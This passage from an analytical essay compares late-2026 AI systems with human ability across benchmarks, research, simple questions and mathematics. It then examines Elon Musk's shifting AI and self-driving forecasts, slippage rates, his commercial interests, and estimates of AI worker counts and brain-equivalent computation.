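It is harder to say whether AI was also ahead of the professionals. They come to each task without background, as a new hire would, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. But METR's calculation leaves out their failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for those failures lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals normally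 differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28. METR (2026) also reported in a March note that correcting a modeling mistake had shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Even the longer estimates would not show that AI can replace a software engineer. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether each one was completed successfully. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it only has to pass automatic tests.

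### Judgment in research

A good researcher also needs to know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments in every case. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

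Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 40/20 = 2.

| Researcher | Efficiency with computing | Quality of final result |
|---|---|---|
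| Best human expert on each problem | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (autumn 2026) | 2.30 | 1.14 |

In the spring the best expert was about twice as efficient as the models, but by the autumn the best model was more than twice as efficient as the expert. These figures are uncertain because the results differ greatly from problem to problem. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency, so even the low end puts it ahead. Its advantage in the final result is much smaller.

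The best of two or three experts is a demanding standard, though well short of the best researcher in the world. The problems also suited the models, because each had a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not faced that harder version and might also have done worse on it. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was entirely new to the literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the human submissions.

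*TasteVal* does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. METR's November update came closer by asking models to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By late 2026 AI could beat good researchers at improving a numerical score on a problem someone else had chosen, but it was worse than people at judgments that can't be measured numerically.

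### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 questions to test whether AI that can do a week's programming can also answer any question that an ordinary person can answer in a minute. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

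The researchers had four people answer each of the 136 original questions using only pen and paper, and individual answers were correct 90.8 percent of the time. Two models from around the time of Musk's testimony scored lower than the people did. On all 544 questions, GPT-5.5 got 84.5 percent right and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.6 percent.

That comparison is unfair to the models in two ways. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both on the panel. They also dropped every original question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before that, people scored 80.3 percent. The results show that the spring models had weaknesses that most people don't have, but they don't establish that people were better at simple questions in general.

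By November the five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent, ahead of a single person even on questions chosen partly because people could answer them. Their results were worse when they had to be right every time. Each model attempted each question six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four of those attempts, drawn at random, would all be correct:

$$\text{pass}^4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

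Here $c$ is the number of correct attempts, and each bracketed term is the number of ways to choose four attempts. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary accuracy of 83 percent but a consistency score of 5/15, or 33 percent. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a group gives the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row.

On this stricter measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 percent, and the top five models averaged 85.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2, which led in freelance work, scored 73.7 percent.

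Nobody knows whether people would do better, because each person answered a question only once and never saw the variants. If mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8 percent of the time would answer sixteen in a row correctly only about 21 percent of the time. But real mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions, so that figure is probably too low. The same calculation would give GPT-6.2 Astra 70 percent, far below its actual score. Although the measure is good evidence that models are unreliable, it only weakly supports the claim that they are less reliable than people.

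People and models differ most clearly in what they get wrong. Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. People did best on the visual questions, at 84 percent, and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, at 76 percent. The models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 83 percent on vision and 98 percent on mathematics. More thinking time helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistency score rose from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematics but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision.

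*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in the models, but the gap is closing. GPT-6.2 Astra had a consistency score of 90.2 percent on the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared with 30.5 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier 2026 model.

### Problems that no person had solved

In the same autumn, AI solved mathematical problems that everyone else who tried had failed to solve. In November 2026, an AI proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues cite a note by Alpöge, dated 20 November, on a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They also cite OpenAI's computer-checked work from September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

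On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn and stretch the vectors (arrows) in a space. If the space has complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator in infinitely many dimensions likewise maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. Claude's paper shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

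On these problems AI did better than all the mathematicians who had worked on them over the years, which is a higher standard than the single-human threshold sets for a field. But a person can solve a problem that nobody else could without being the best at everything in related areas. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s after more than three centuries of failed attempts, but this did not show that he was the best living geometer. The AI results are more impressive in their breadth, because they span number theory, fluid equations and operator theory within about three months. By December AI was plausibly at least as good as the best mathematicians at proving theorems, though nobody has tested whether it is as good at deciding which ones are worth proving.

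### Is that "as smart as any human"?

If Musk's phrase means matching the most able person in every field, the answer is no if people still do better in even one. In December 2026 they did better in several. Professionals did better than AI on 59 percent of the freelance projects. METR's researchers could judge which evaluations were useful, but the models could not produce a useful one. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on *Humanity's First Exam* rose by only 0.1 points when it had four tries at each question, so it got about eleven simple questions wrong nearly every time. Strength in one field can't offset weakness in another under this standard, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not make up for these failures.

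If physical work counts, it is where AI lags people most. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, compared with 39.4 percent for Opus 5.5. That is fast progress, but the test takes place in a simulation, and Anthropic gives no human score. These results give no reason to think that a robot could replace an average plumber.

On a looser interpretation, AI only needs more overall mental ability than any one person, much as a decathlete can win without winning every event. The case for this is much stronger, because no person could score 74 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, finish week-long programming tasks, design experiments more efficiently than specialists and settle the invariant subspace problem. The best evidence against it is Epoch's test, where ordinary employees meet a standard that the strongest models don't. Whether AI had reached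 this looser threshold by December depends on how much weight one gives to breadth of knowledge compared with dependable judgment, and reasonable people could disagree. In April the case was weak, because AI had no comparable results in mathematics and was only half as efficient as the best experts at designing experiments.

By April 2026, AI was therefore outperforming most people on a broad set of mental tasks. In December it was still not smarter than every individual human, a level Musk had once expected it to reach in 2025.

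| Domain | Comparison group | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | Random adult | Ahead | Far ahead |
| Exam knowledge | Leading expert in each subject | Unclear | Unclear |
| Freelance projects | Random adult | Probably slightly ahead | Very likely ahead |
| Freelance projects | Professional hired for the project | Behind on at least four in five | Behind on nearly three in five |
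| Long software tasks | Random adult | Far ahead | Far ahead |
| Long software tasks | Skilled professional without background | Mixed; about half of 12-hour tasks completed | Mixed; about half of week-long tasks completed |
| Designing AI experiments | Best of at least two experts | Behind | Ahead |
| Open-ended research judgment | Trained researchers | Probably behind | Behind |
| Simple questions, one attempt | One person with pen and paper | Slightly behind on questions chosen to trip AI | Ahead |
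| Famous open problems in mathematics | Best mathematicians | Behind | Ahead on several problems |
| Physical work | Random adult | Behind | Probably behind |

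## Musk's earlier and later AI forecasts

Musk has been predicting when AI will overtake people since at least 2020, and every predicted date that has passed was wrong. Between spring 2024 and April 2026, he moved his date for AI surpassing any single human from 2025 to 2027. His date for AI surpassing all of humanity moved back and forth between about 2027 and 2031. In April 2024 he made a similar five-year forecast about computing power, and in January and July 2026 he said AI would surpass all of humanity in five years.

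In this table, words without quotation marks are paraphrases, and "open" means that the due date has not yet arrived.

| Date | Venue | Exact words | Threshold | Horizon | Due date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | New York Times interview | "vastly smarter than humans" | Unclear | Under 5 years | July 2025 | Missed |
| 12 July 2023 | Online talk with two members of Congress | "digital superintelligence in roughly the five- or six-year timeframe" | Single-human | 5–6 years | July 2028 to July 2029 | Open |
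| 14 July 2023 | xAI launch talk | AGI by 2029, give or take a year | Unclear | 5–7 years | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| 13 March 2024 | Post on X | "smarter than any single human next year" | Single-human | Under 2 years | End of 2025 | Missed |
| 13 March 2024 | Same post | "By 2029, AI is probably smarter than all humans combined" | All-humanity | 5–6 years | 2029 | Open |
| 8 April 2024 | Interview with Nicolai Tangen | "smarter than any one human, probably, by the end of next year" | Single-human | 21 months | End of 2025 | Missed |
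| 8 April 2024 | Same interview | "sentient compute" of AI exceeds all humans | All-humanity, by computation | 5 years | April 2029 | Open |
| December 2024 | Post on X | Increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | Single-human | 1 year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| December 2024 | Same post | Maybe all humans by 2027 or 2028, almost certainly by 2030 | All-humanity | 3–6 years | 2027 to 2030 | Open |
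| October 2025 | Post on X | 10 percent chance, and rising, that Grok 5 is AGI | AGI | None given | Release of Grok 5 | Open |
| January 2026 | *Moonshots* podcast | AGI this year | AGI | Under 1 year | End of 2026 | Open, with weeks left |
| January 2026 | Same podcast | "by 2030 AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined" | All-humanity | 4–5 years | 2030 | Open |
| 22 January 2026 | Davos | "by the end of this year", "no later than next year" | Single-human | 1–2 years | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | Open |
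| 22 January 2026 | Davos | "by 2030 or 2031, call it five years from now" | All-humanity | 5 years | 2030 or 2031 | Open |
| March 2026 | Reply on X | About three years sounds right | Unclear | 3 years | March 2029 | Open |
| 28 April 2026 | Testimony | "as soon as next year" | Single-human | 8–20 months | 2027 | Open |
| July 2026 | The Economist interview | "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" | All-humanity | About 5 years | July 2031 | Open |
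| December 2026 | Tim Pool's podcast | Orders of magnitude smarter than all people combined | Far beyond all-humanity | 10–15 years | 2036 to 2041 | Open |

### Any single human

The 2020 forecast is the hardest to classify, because "humans" could mean typical people, the best people or everyone together. *Elon Musk: Grimes and I have this debate* (2020), The Irish Times' reprint of the New York Times interview, reports that Musk's confidence came from working with AI at Tesla. He added that his forecast did not mean that "everything goes to hell in five years", only that "things get unstable or weird". By July 2025 AI knew more than most people but was not vastly smarter than people in general. Three months later, the best agent Mazeika and colleagues tested still failed at nearly every freelance project.

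Musk made a much more precise forecast on 12 July 2023, when he told two members of Congress that he would be surprised if digital superintelligence did not exist in five or six years. Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years* quotes his definition, "smarter than any human, at anything", and his remark that being smarter than the sum of all humans is "a higher bar". His 2023 forecast therefore concerns AI that is smarter than any individual human.

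Musk may well have meant "the sum of human intelligence" literally in his July 2026 forecast, because his remark three years earlier clearly distinguished between AI surpassing each individual and AI surpassing humanity as a whole. The 2026 interview taken alone, however, suggests that he was comparing AI with each individual.

Two days after the talk with the members of Congress, Musk launched xAI in another online event. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023), he thought AGI by 2029 was realistic. A listener's forum notes, *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, add that he was agreeing with the inventor Ray Kurzweil to within a year.

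Eight months later Musk brought the date forward by about three years. After Kurzweil told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would match any person by 2029, Musk replied on X that it would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* quotes the post in full, and Modern Ghana's *‘AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029’* dates it to 13 March 2024.

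In April he repeated the forecast to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Teslarati's *Elon Musk thinks we’ll have AI smarter than any one human* quotes him as expecting it by the end of 2025. According to HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024), he also said in the conversation that AGI, if it means AI smarter than the smartest human, was "probably next year, within two years". Two years would extend the deadline to April 2026, which has also passed.

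The forecast depended on there being enough electricity and hardware, according to a news report carried in Slashdot's *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence Next Year*. Musk told Tangen that a shortage of advanced chips was holding up Grok 2, which took about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train, and that Grok 3 would need 100,000. The shortage is a poor excuse for the forecast's failure, because xAI, his own company, still built Grok 3 and released it in February 2025.

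In his December 2024 post, Musk still expected AI to outdo every human by the end of 2025, but he seems to have lost confidence as the date approached. In September 2025 he wrote on X that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, and that he had never thought so before. In October he put the chance at 10 percent and rising. These posts don't strictly contradict the earlier one, because another company could have reached AGI first. Still, someone who expected AI to outdo every human within three months would probably have given his own next model better odds.

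He gave new dates in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he predicted AGI for that year on the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*. At Davos on 22 January, he told Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he added that it would happen in 2027 at the latest. In his April testimony, the earliest date he gave was 2027.

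### All of humanity

In a March 2024 post, Musk gave 2029 as the date when AI would surpass all of humanity's intellect. A few weeks later he gave Tangen a five-year forecast, which reporters described quite differently. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, wrote that AI would be smarter than every human on earth. Slashdot's report said that AI's capabilities would probably exceed those of all humans. Teslarati quotes Musk as saying that the "total amount of, sort of, sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed all humans.

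Compute is the industry's word for computing power. Musk was apparently comparing how much computing similar to thinking is done by machines with how much is done by human brains. This is the computation reading of "smarter than humanity", and AI could meet it without being better than people at any particular task. The Tangen forecast is therefore not an exact precedent for Musk's July 2026 forecast, even though both cover five years.

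In July 2026, Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) paraphrased him as predicting that "AI compute" would exceed the sum of all human intelligence, but the transcripts of the interview have only "AI" in that sentence, without "compute".

His boldest forecast came between these two, in December 2024, when he wrote that AI might surpass all humans by 2027 or 2028 and put the probability that it would do so by 2030 at about 100 percent. In January 2026 he told Diamandis he was "confident" of 2030. Later that month, at Davos, he said "probably by 2030 or 2031" and compared AI with humanity "collectively". He is unlikely to have learned anything that month that justified adding a year. He seems to give round numbers, so a one-year difference between any two of his statements may mean very little.

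Musk's reply to a post on X in March 2026 doesn't fit his series of forecasts. According to Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026), someone had shared a video with the claim that humanity had three years left, and Musk agreed that this sounded about right for AI surpassing human intelligence. That would be March 2029, which is well before the date he gave at Davos two months earlier for AI surpassing all of humanity, and well after the latest date he gave there for AI surpassing any single human. Because it is unclear which he meant, the reply is too vague to use in calculating slippage.

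Musk's confidence fell as his dates changed. In December 2024 he thought it practically certain that AI would surpass humanity by 2030. By July 2026 he said only that it "may" do so by about 2031, and called this a guess. He has not publicly explained why he changed his mind.

### How fast the dates moved

Slippage is how far the due date of a repeated forecast moves later from one statement to the next. Dividing it by the time between the statements gives a rate:

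$$r = \frac{D_2 - D_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the days on which Musk made the two forecasts, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are their due dates. A rate of 0 means he kept the same date. At a rate of 1, the due date moves one day later for each day that passes, so it never gets closer. A negative rate means he moved the date earlier.

The calculations below use the latest date that each forecast's wording allows, so "next year" means 31 December of the year after the forecast. For the December 2024 forecast, they use 2028, the date qualified with "maybe".

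| Threshold | Earlier forecast (due date) | Later forecast (due date) | Months between | Change in due date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-human | July 2023 (July 2029) | April 2026 (end of 2027) | 33 | 18 months earlier | −0.5 |
| Single-human | April 2024 (end of 2025) | April 2026 (end of 2027) | 25 | 24 months later | 1.0 |
| All-humanity | March 2024 (end of 2029) | July 2026 (July 2031) | 28 | 19 months later | 0.7 |
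| All-humanity | December 2024 (end of 2028) | July 2026 (July 2031) | 19 | 31 months later | 1.6 |

From spring 2024 onward, Musk's forecast date for AI surpassing any single human slipped by about one year per year. Measured from July 2023, however, the date has moved earlier, because his forecast that month had a later deadline than his testimony. If "as soon as next year" in the testimony refers to January 2027, the date has slipped by only 0.5 years per year since April 2024.

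Throughout 2024, Musk predicted that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and he gave a new date once that one had passed. One large revision in two years is too little to establish that he will keep postponing the date, though it wouldn't be surprising if he did.

Musk's date for AI exceeding all of humanity went from 2029 to 2027 or 2028, then to 2030, and then to about 2031. The date moves unevenly when he names a calendar year, but when he repeats "five years" it moves one year later for every year that passes. His five-year forecast in April 2024 implied April 2029, which was less than three years away when he said five years again in July 2026. The change from "sentient compute" to "intelligence" may account for some of the difference, but both of his five-year forecasts in 2026 concern intelligence, and they were made six months apart with implied dates six months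 apart.

Musk's five-year deadline therefore keeps moving later as time passes. He may use "five years" to mean "soon" rather than as the result of a calculation. The calendar years he has named are a better record of his forecasts, and on the whole they have slipped more slowly.

Musk probably thinks of the two thresholds as linked. He put them about four years apart in March 2024 and again at Davos, and the dates he forecast in April and July 2026 are a similar distance apart. Only his December 2024 post had a shorter gap, two to three years. If the single-human date slips past 2027, he will probably move the all-humanity date as well.

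### The ten-year forecasts

In December 2026, a Musk forecast of 10 to 15 years appeared in the Russian press. Медведева (2026), in *«Удар по лицу»: Илон Маск испугался скорости развития ИИ*, a report for the Russian television station Channel Five, traces it to an interview with the podcaster Tim Pool. In the quotation, translated from Russian, Musk says that in 10 to 15 years there will very likely be billions of robots, and that AI will be orders of magnitude smarter than all people combined. According to the page title, AI will surpass humanity in 15 years, which looks like a much longer timeline than his five-year forecast but leaves out how far ahead he expects AI to be by then.

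An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Musk was describing AI at least a hundred times smarter than humanity, which would have to come after AI had matched humanity. He told Diamandis in January that AI was improving about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI that equaled humanity in July 2031 would be a hundred times smarter by July 2033. The December forecast is therefore compatible with the July one and doesn't count as a delay, though it is also compatible with AI surpassing humanity several years later.

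It is closest to the ten-year forecasts in the July interview. Musk told Beddoes that the most likely outcome was an "age of amazing abundance", in which anyone could have anything they could think of, and invited her to check in 2036. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control by then, and compared them to chimpanzees trying to govern a far more intelligent species. Six months earlier at Davos, he had told Fink that he didn't know what would happen in ten years.

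Beddoes also pressed Musk on his old estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity. The summary published with the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* says he maintained this estimate, but Beddoes, not Musk, mentioned the numbers. Musk answered that the risk was "not zero". When she asked again, he talked about the eventual cooling of the universe.

The word "superintelligence" is no longer a reliable sign of what Musk thinks AI can do. Медведева reports that President Trump signed an order in 2026 for US authorities to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in official documents, and that Musk supported the change in October. Musk used the two terms interchangeably in the Pool interview.

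This may explain an apparent contradiction. Investment Watch Blog quoted Musk in November 2026 as saying that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". By his 2023 definition, that would mean AI was already better than any human at anything, which it was not. Two weeks later he spoke of superintelligent robots as still to come. *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'* (Welch, 2026) covers an interview from the same weekend, probably the one with Pool, in which Musk said such robots were the only way for the United States to avoid bankruptcy. If the November quotation is accurate, he may have been celebrating a particular advance rather than declaring that AI had passed the single-human threshold.

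### Was he closer than the sceptics?

Musk's missed dates show that his forecasts are imprecise, but not that he was further from the truth than people who expected slower progress. When Musk launched xAI, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reported that AGI was expected to take at least another decade, or until July 2033 at the earliest. By December 2026, AI was already ahead of most people at a broad set of mental tasks, which is much more progress than one would expect a third of the way through a ten-year wait.

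Musk's 2024 forecasts pointed to the end of 2025 for AI smarter than any single human. He will have been closer than a sceptic who predicted July 2033 if AI reaches that threshold before about October 2029, the midpoint between the two dates. This comparison slightly favours the sceptic, because Hagy defined AGI as AI with human-like cognitive abilities, which is an easier standard than surpassing the ablest person in every field.

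In July 2023 Musk forecast that AI would become smarter than any human at anything in five or six years. This was far bolder than Hagy's ten-year forecast, but it allowed about three more years than Musk's own forecast the following spring. He would have a much better record if he had kept to the 2023 forecast, which still looked possible in December 2026 and may turn out to be his most successful.

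His 2024 forecasts already look much too early. In April 2024 he expected AI to surpass any individual human in about 21 months. If that happens at the end of 2027, it will have taken about 45 months, a little more than twice as long. Applying the same factor to the five years he gave in July 2026 would put the all-humanity threshold in about 2037. This is a rough correction from a single case, and it assumes that his forecast for 2027 comes true. But it shows that his forecasts could be useful evidence of fast progress even if their dates are unreliable.

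Musk may not aim for precision. He ended the Davos conversation by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be an "optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". This was advice about attitude rather than forecasting, but a person who follows it will tend to name early dates. In July, however, he told The Economist, "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass." The Economist compared his view of himself to Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

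### The record on self-driving cars

Musk has been forecasting self-driving Teslas for longer, and more of those dates have passed. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither forecast came true.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. According to Teslarati, the service was limited to a small group of riders in a limited area, and a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of every car to watch for danger. Musk said Tesla would begin reducing the number of these employees "within a month or two". At Davos, he called self-driving cars "essentially a solved problem" and predicted that robotaxis would be "very, very widespread" in the United States by the end of 2026.

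In 2016 Musk had expected to wait about 14 months. It took more than eight and a half years to get a supervised taxi service in part of one city, which is less than he had promised. Morris found similar delays in Musk's other businesses. Musk originally said SpaceX would fly to Mars by 2024, but by that year the tentative date was 2029. Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late.

These cases are weaker evidence about his AI forecasts than they first appear. Tesla's dates depended on its own engineers. Musk was pushing them to meet those dates, and an ambitious deadline can be a way of managing people. Progress in AI depends on several competing laboratories, most of which he doesn't control, so his forecast may still come true if xAI falls behind. In the July interview he said that Anthropic was the current leader.

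But both kinds of forecast depend on how long it takes to fix the last weaknesses. A car that handles 99 percent of situations is still not safe enough to drive itself, and engineers have to spend years on rare cases such as unusual roadworks. Similarly, AI that surpasses people in most fields hasn't surpassed every human "at anything" until it has overcome its last weakness. Anyone who extrapolates from the fastest improvements will underestimate how long that takes.

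### His commercial interests

For as long as Musk has owned an AI company, he has profited, or tried to profit, from the belief that powerful AI is close. He gave his July 2023 forecast to the members of Congress hours after announcing xAI. When he spoke to Tangen in April 2024, he was seeking billions from investors for the company, at a valuation of $18 billion according to Morris. He had also recently filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI, and a forecast that AGI was near suited his side of the case.

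SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. The Economist reports that the market valued the combined company at $2.6 trillion soon after trading began, but at only $1.6 trillion by the time of the July interview, when the shares were a fifth below the price at which they had first traded. Musk holds more than 80 percent of the votes. He told Beddoes that SpaceX went public because a private company could have only a few thousand shareholders and he wanted the public to be able to own a piece of it.

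Some of his forecasts promote his products directly. He told Fink that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, and SpaceX plans to launch data centers into orbit. He told Diamandis that Tesla's Optimus robots working as great surgeons would probably outnumber human surgeons by 2030. His safety proposal could also help him. He wants leading laboratories to have a week or two to inspect each other's models before release, which would give his own company an early look at its rivals' models.

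Musk's business interest in AI does not make his forecast false, and readers can judge the evidence for it separately from his motives. In 2020, three years before he founded xAI, he already expected rapid progress, although he had a stake in AI through Tesla by then. He may have entered the AI business because of his beliefs about AI. At the xAI launch he said that AGI seemed likely to happen anyway, so he could be a spectator or a participant. In July 2026 he similarly said that one could be sad about it or "join the club".

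His interests matter more for how much anyone should learn from hearing the forecast. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will surpass humanity within five years. Suppose also that Musk would predict this 90 percent of the time if it were going to happen and 80 percent of the time if it weren't, because he has reason to say it either way. His prediction should then raise the listener's estimate only slightly:

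$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.80} \approx 0.11$$

For a forecaster who would make the prediction only 20 percent of the time if it were false, the same calculation gives 33 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why Musk's interests and habit of early predictions make his forecast weak evidence for the claim, though not evidence against it.

The Economist, quoted by Grunberg in *Task*, has also questioned whether Musk acts on what he says, arguing that he is helping to create a technology that he expects to make him powerless, and that he prepares for a world without money while behaving as if none of this were true. Selling shares makes little sense if money will be meaningless in ten years, but Musk said only that AI "may" surpass humanity in five, and someone unsure of the future has good reason to keep making money. His behavior suggests that he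 is less certain of these dates than his boldest statements imply.

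## Can AI go from matching one person to exceeding everyone in five years?

Musk's two latest forecasts are that AI will be as smart as any human by the end of 2027 and will exceed the sum of human intelligence by July 2031, about three and a half years later. People who expect such a quick step usually point out that developers can copy software, the copies can think faster than people, companies install more computing capacity every year, and AI can help improve AI. All of this is already true to some extent. Extra copies and chips only increase the amount of mental work, which is enough for the total-work and computation readings, but to beat people working together, AI also has to get better at the work.

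### What copying adds

A hospital that needs another good surgeon may wait ten years for one to train. A company that has trained one good AI model can copy it in minutes, and the chips it used for training can then run a large number of copies. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose the run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and a copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to think at human speed. The number of copies that the same chips could run at once is:

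$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{8.64\times10^{6}\times10^{15}} \approx 58{,}000$$

Each copy can work all 168 hours of the week, the same hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, so together the copies would equal about 240,000 full-time human workers.

Running the copies faster doesn't raise that total, because a copy running at three times human speed uses three times as much computing. Speed does help with work whose steps must be done in order. If each error in a program appears only after the previous one is fixed, a thousand people can't debug it much faster than one person, but a single faster worker can. METR's tests suggest that AI already has this speed advantage in software.

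Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a million copies of GPT-6.2 Astra would fail the same simple questions as a single copy. The figure of 240,000 workers depends on each copy being able to do a whole job, which no model could do in December 2026.

### The count of human-equivalent workers

Suppose there are $W$ human-equivalent workers today and their number grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The number of years until there are as many of them as there are people is:

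$$t = \frac{\ln(8{,}000{,}000{,}000 / W)}{\ln g}$$

If the number starts at 1 million, it has to grow 8,000-fold. That takes about 3.9 years if it grows tenfold each year and 8.2 years if it triples each year. These inputs are illustrations, because nobody has measured $W$.

| Workers today | Years at 3× a year | Years at 4.6× a year | Years at 10× a year | Yearly growth needed for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
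| 100,000 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 9.6× |
| 1 million | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 6.0× |
| 10 million | 6.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.8× |
| 100 million | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.4× |

The answer depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. A tenfold error in $W$ changes the date by one year if growth is tenfold a year, and by about two years if it is threefold. If the target were only the 4 billion people of working age, AI would reach it 0.3 to 0.6 years sooner.

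The middle column uses the most relevant measurement. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster than its raw computing capacity (4.6-fold versus 2.6-fold) because newer chips run AI models more efficiently than their arithmetic speed suggests. At 4.6-fold growth a year, 1 million workers would become 8 billion in a little under six years.

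Li's estimate combines chip sales with an index of how well chips run AI, so it presumably leaves out efficiency gains from better models. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even a 9-fold fall would put tenfold growth in the number of AI workers of a fixed ability within reach, provided that companies kept buying chips. But the number of AI workers as good as today's best model grows much faster than the number as good as the best model at any given time, because the newest models usually need the most computing.

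A lack of demand is unlikely to limit the number for now. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

The formula also assumes that $W$ already has a definite value, but until AI can do a whole job alone, $W$ depends on how one counts partial help. The count should therefore start when AI comes close to the single-human threshold. If that happened at the end of 2027 with 1 million AI workers running, their number would have to grow thirteenfold each year to reach 8 billion by July 2031.

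### The computation of eight billion brains

The computation reading requires estimating only how much computing brains and chips do, not how useful AI is. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which compares several ways to estimate the brain's computation. One is to count the signals between brain cells and the arithmetic needed to imitate each. Another is to start with a part of the brain that software already imitates, such as the part that handles vision, and scale up to the whole brain. Physics also sets an upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain runs on a limited supply.

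To estimate how much computation would match what the brain can do, Carlsmith gave most weight to counting its signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. He was estimating what would be enough, and a more efficient design than the brain's might need less.

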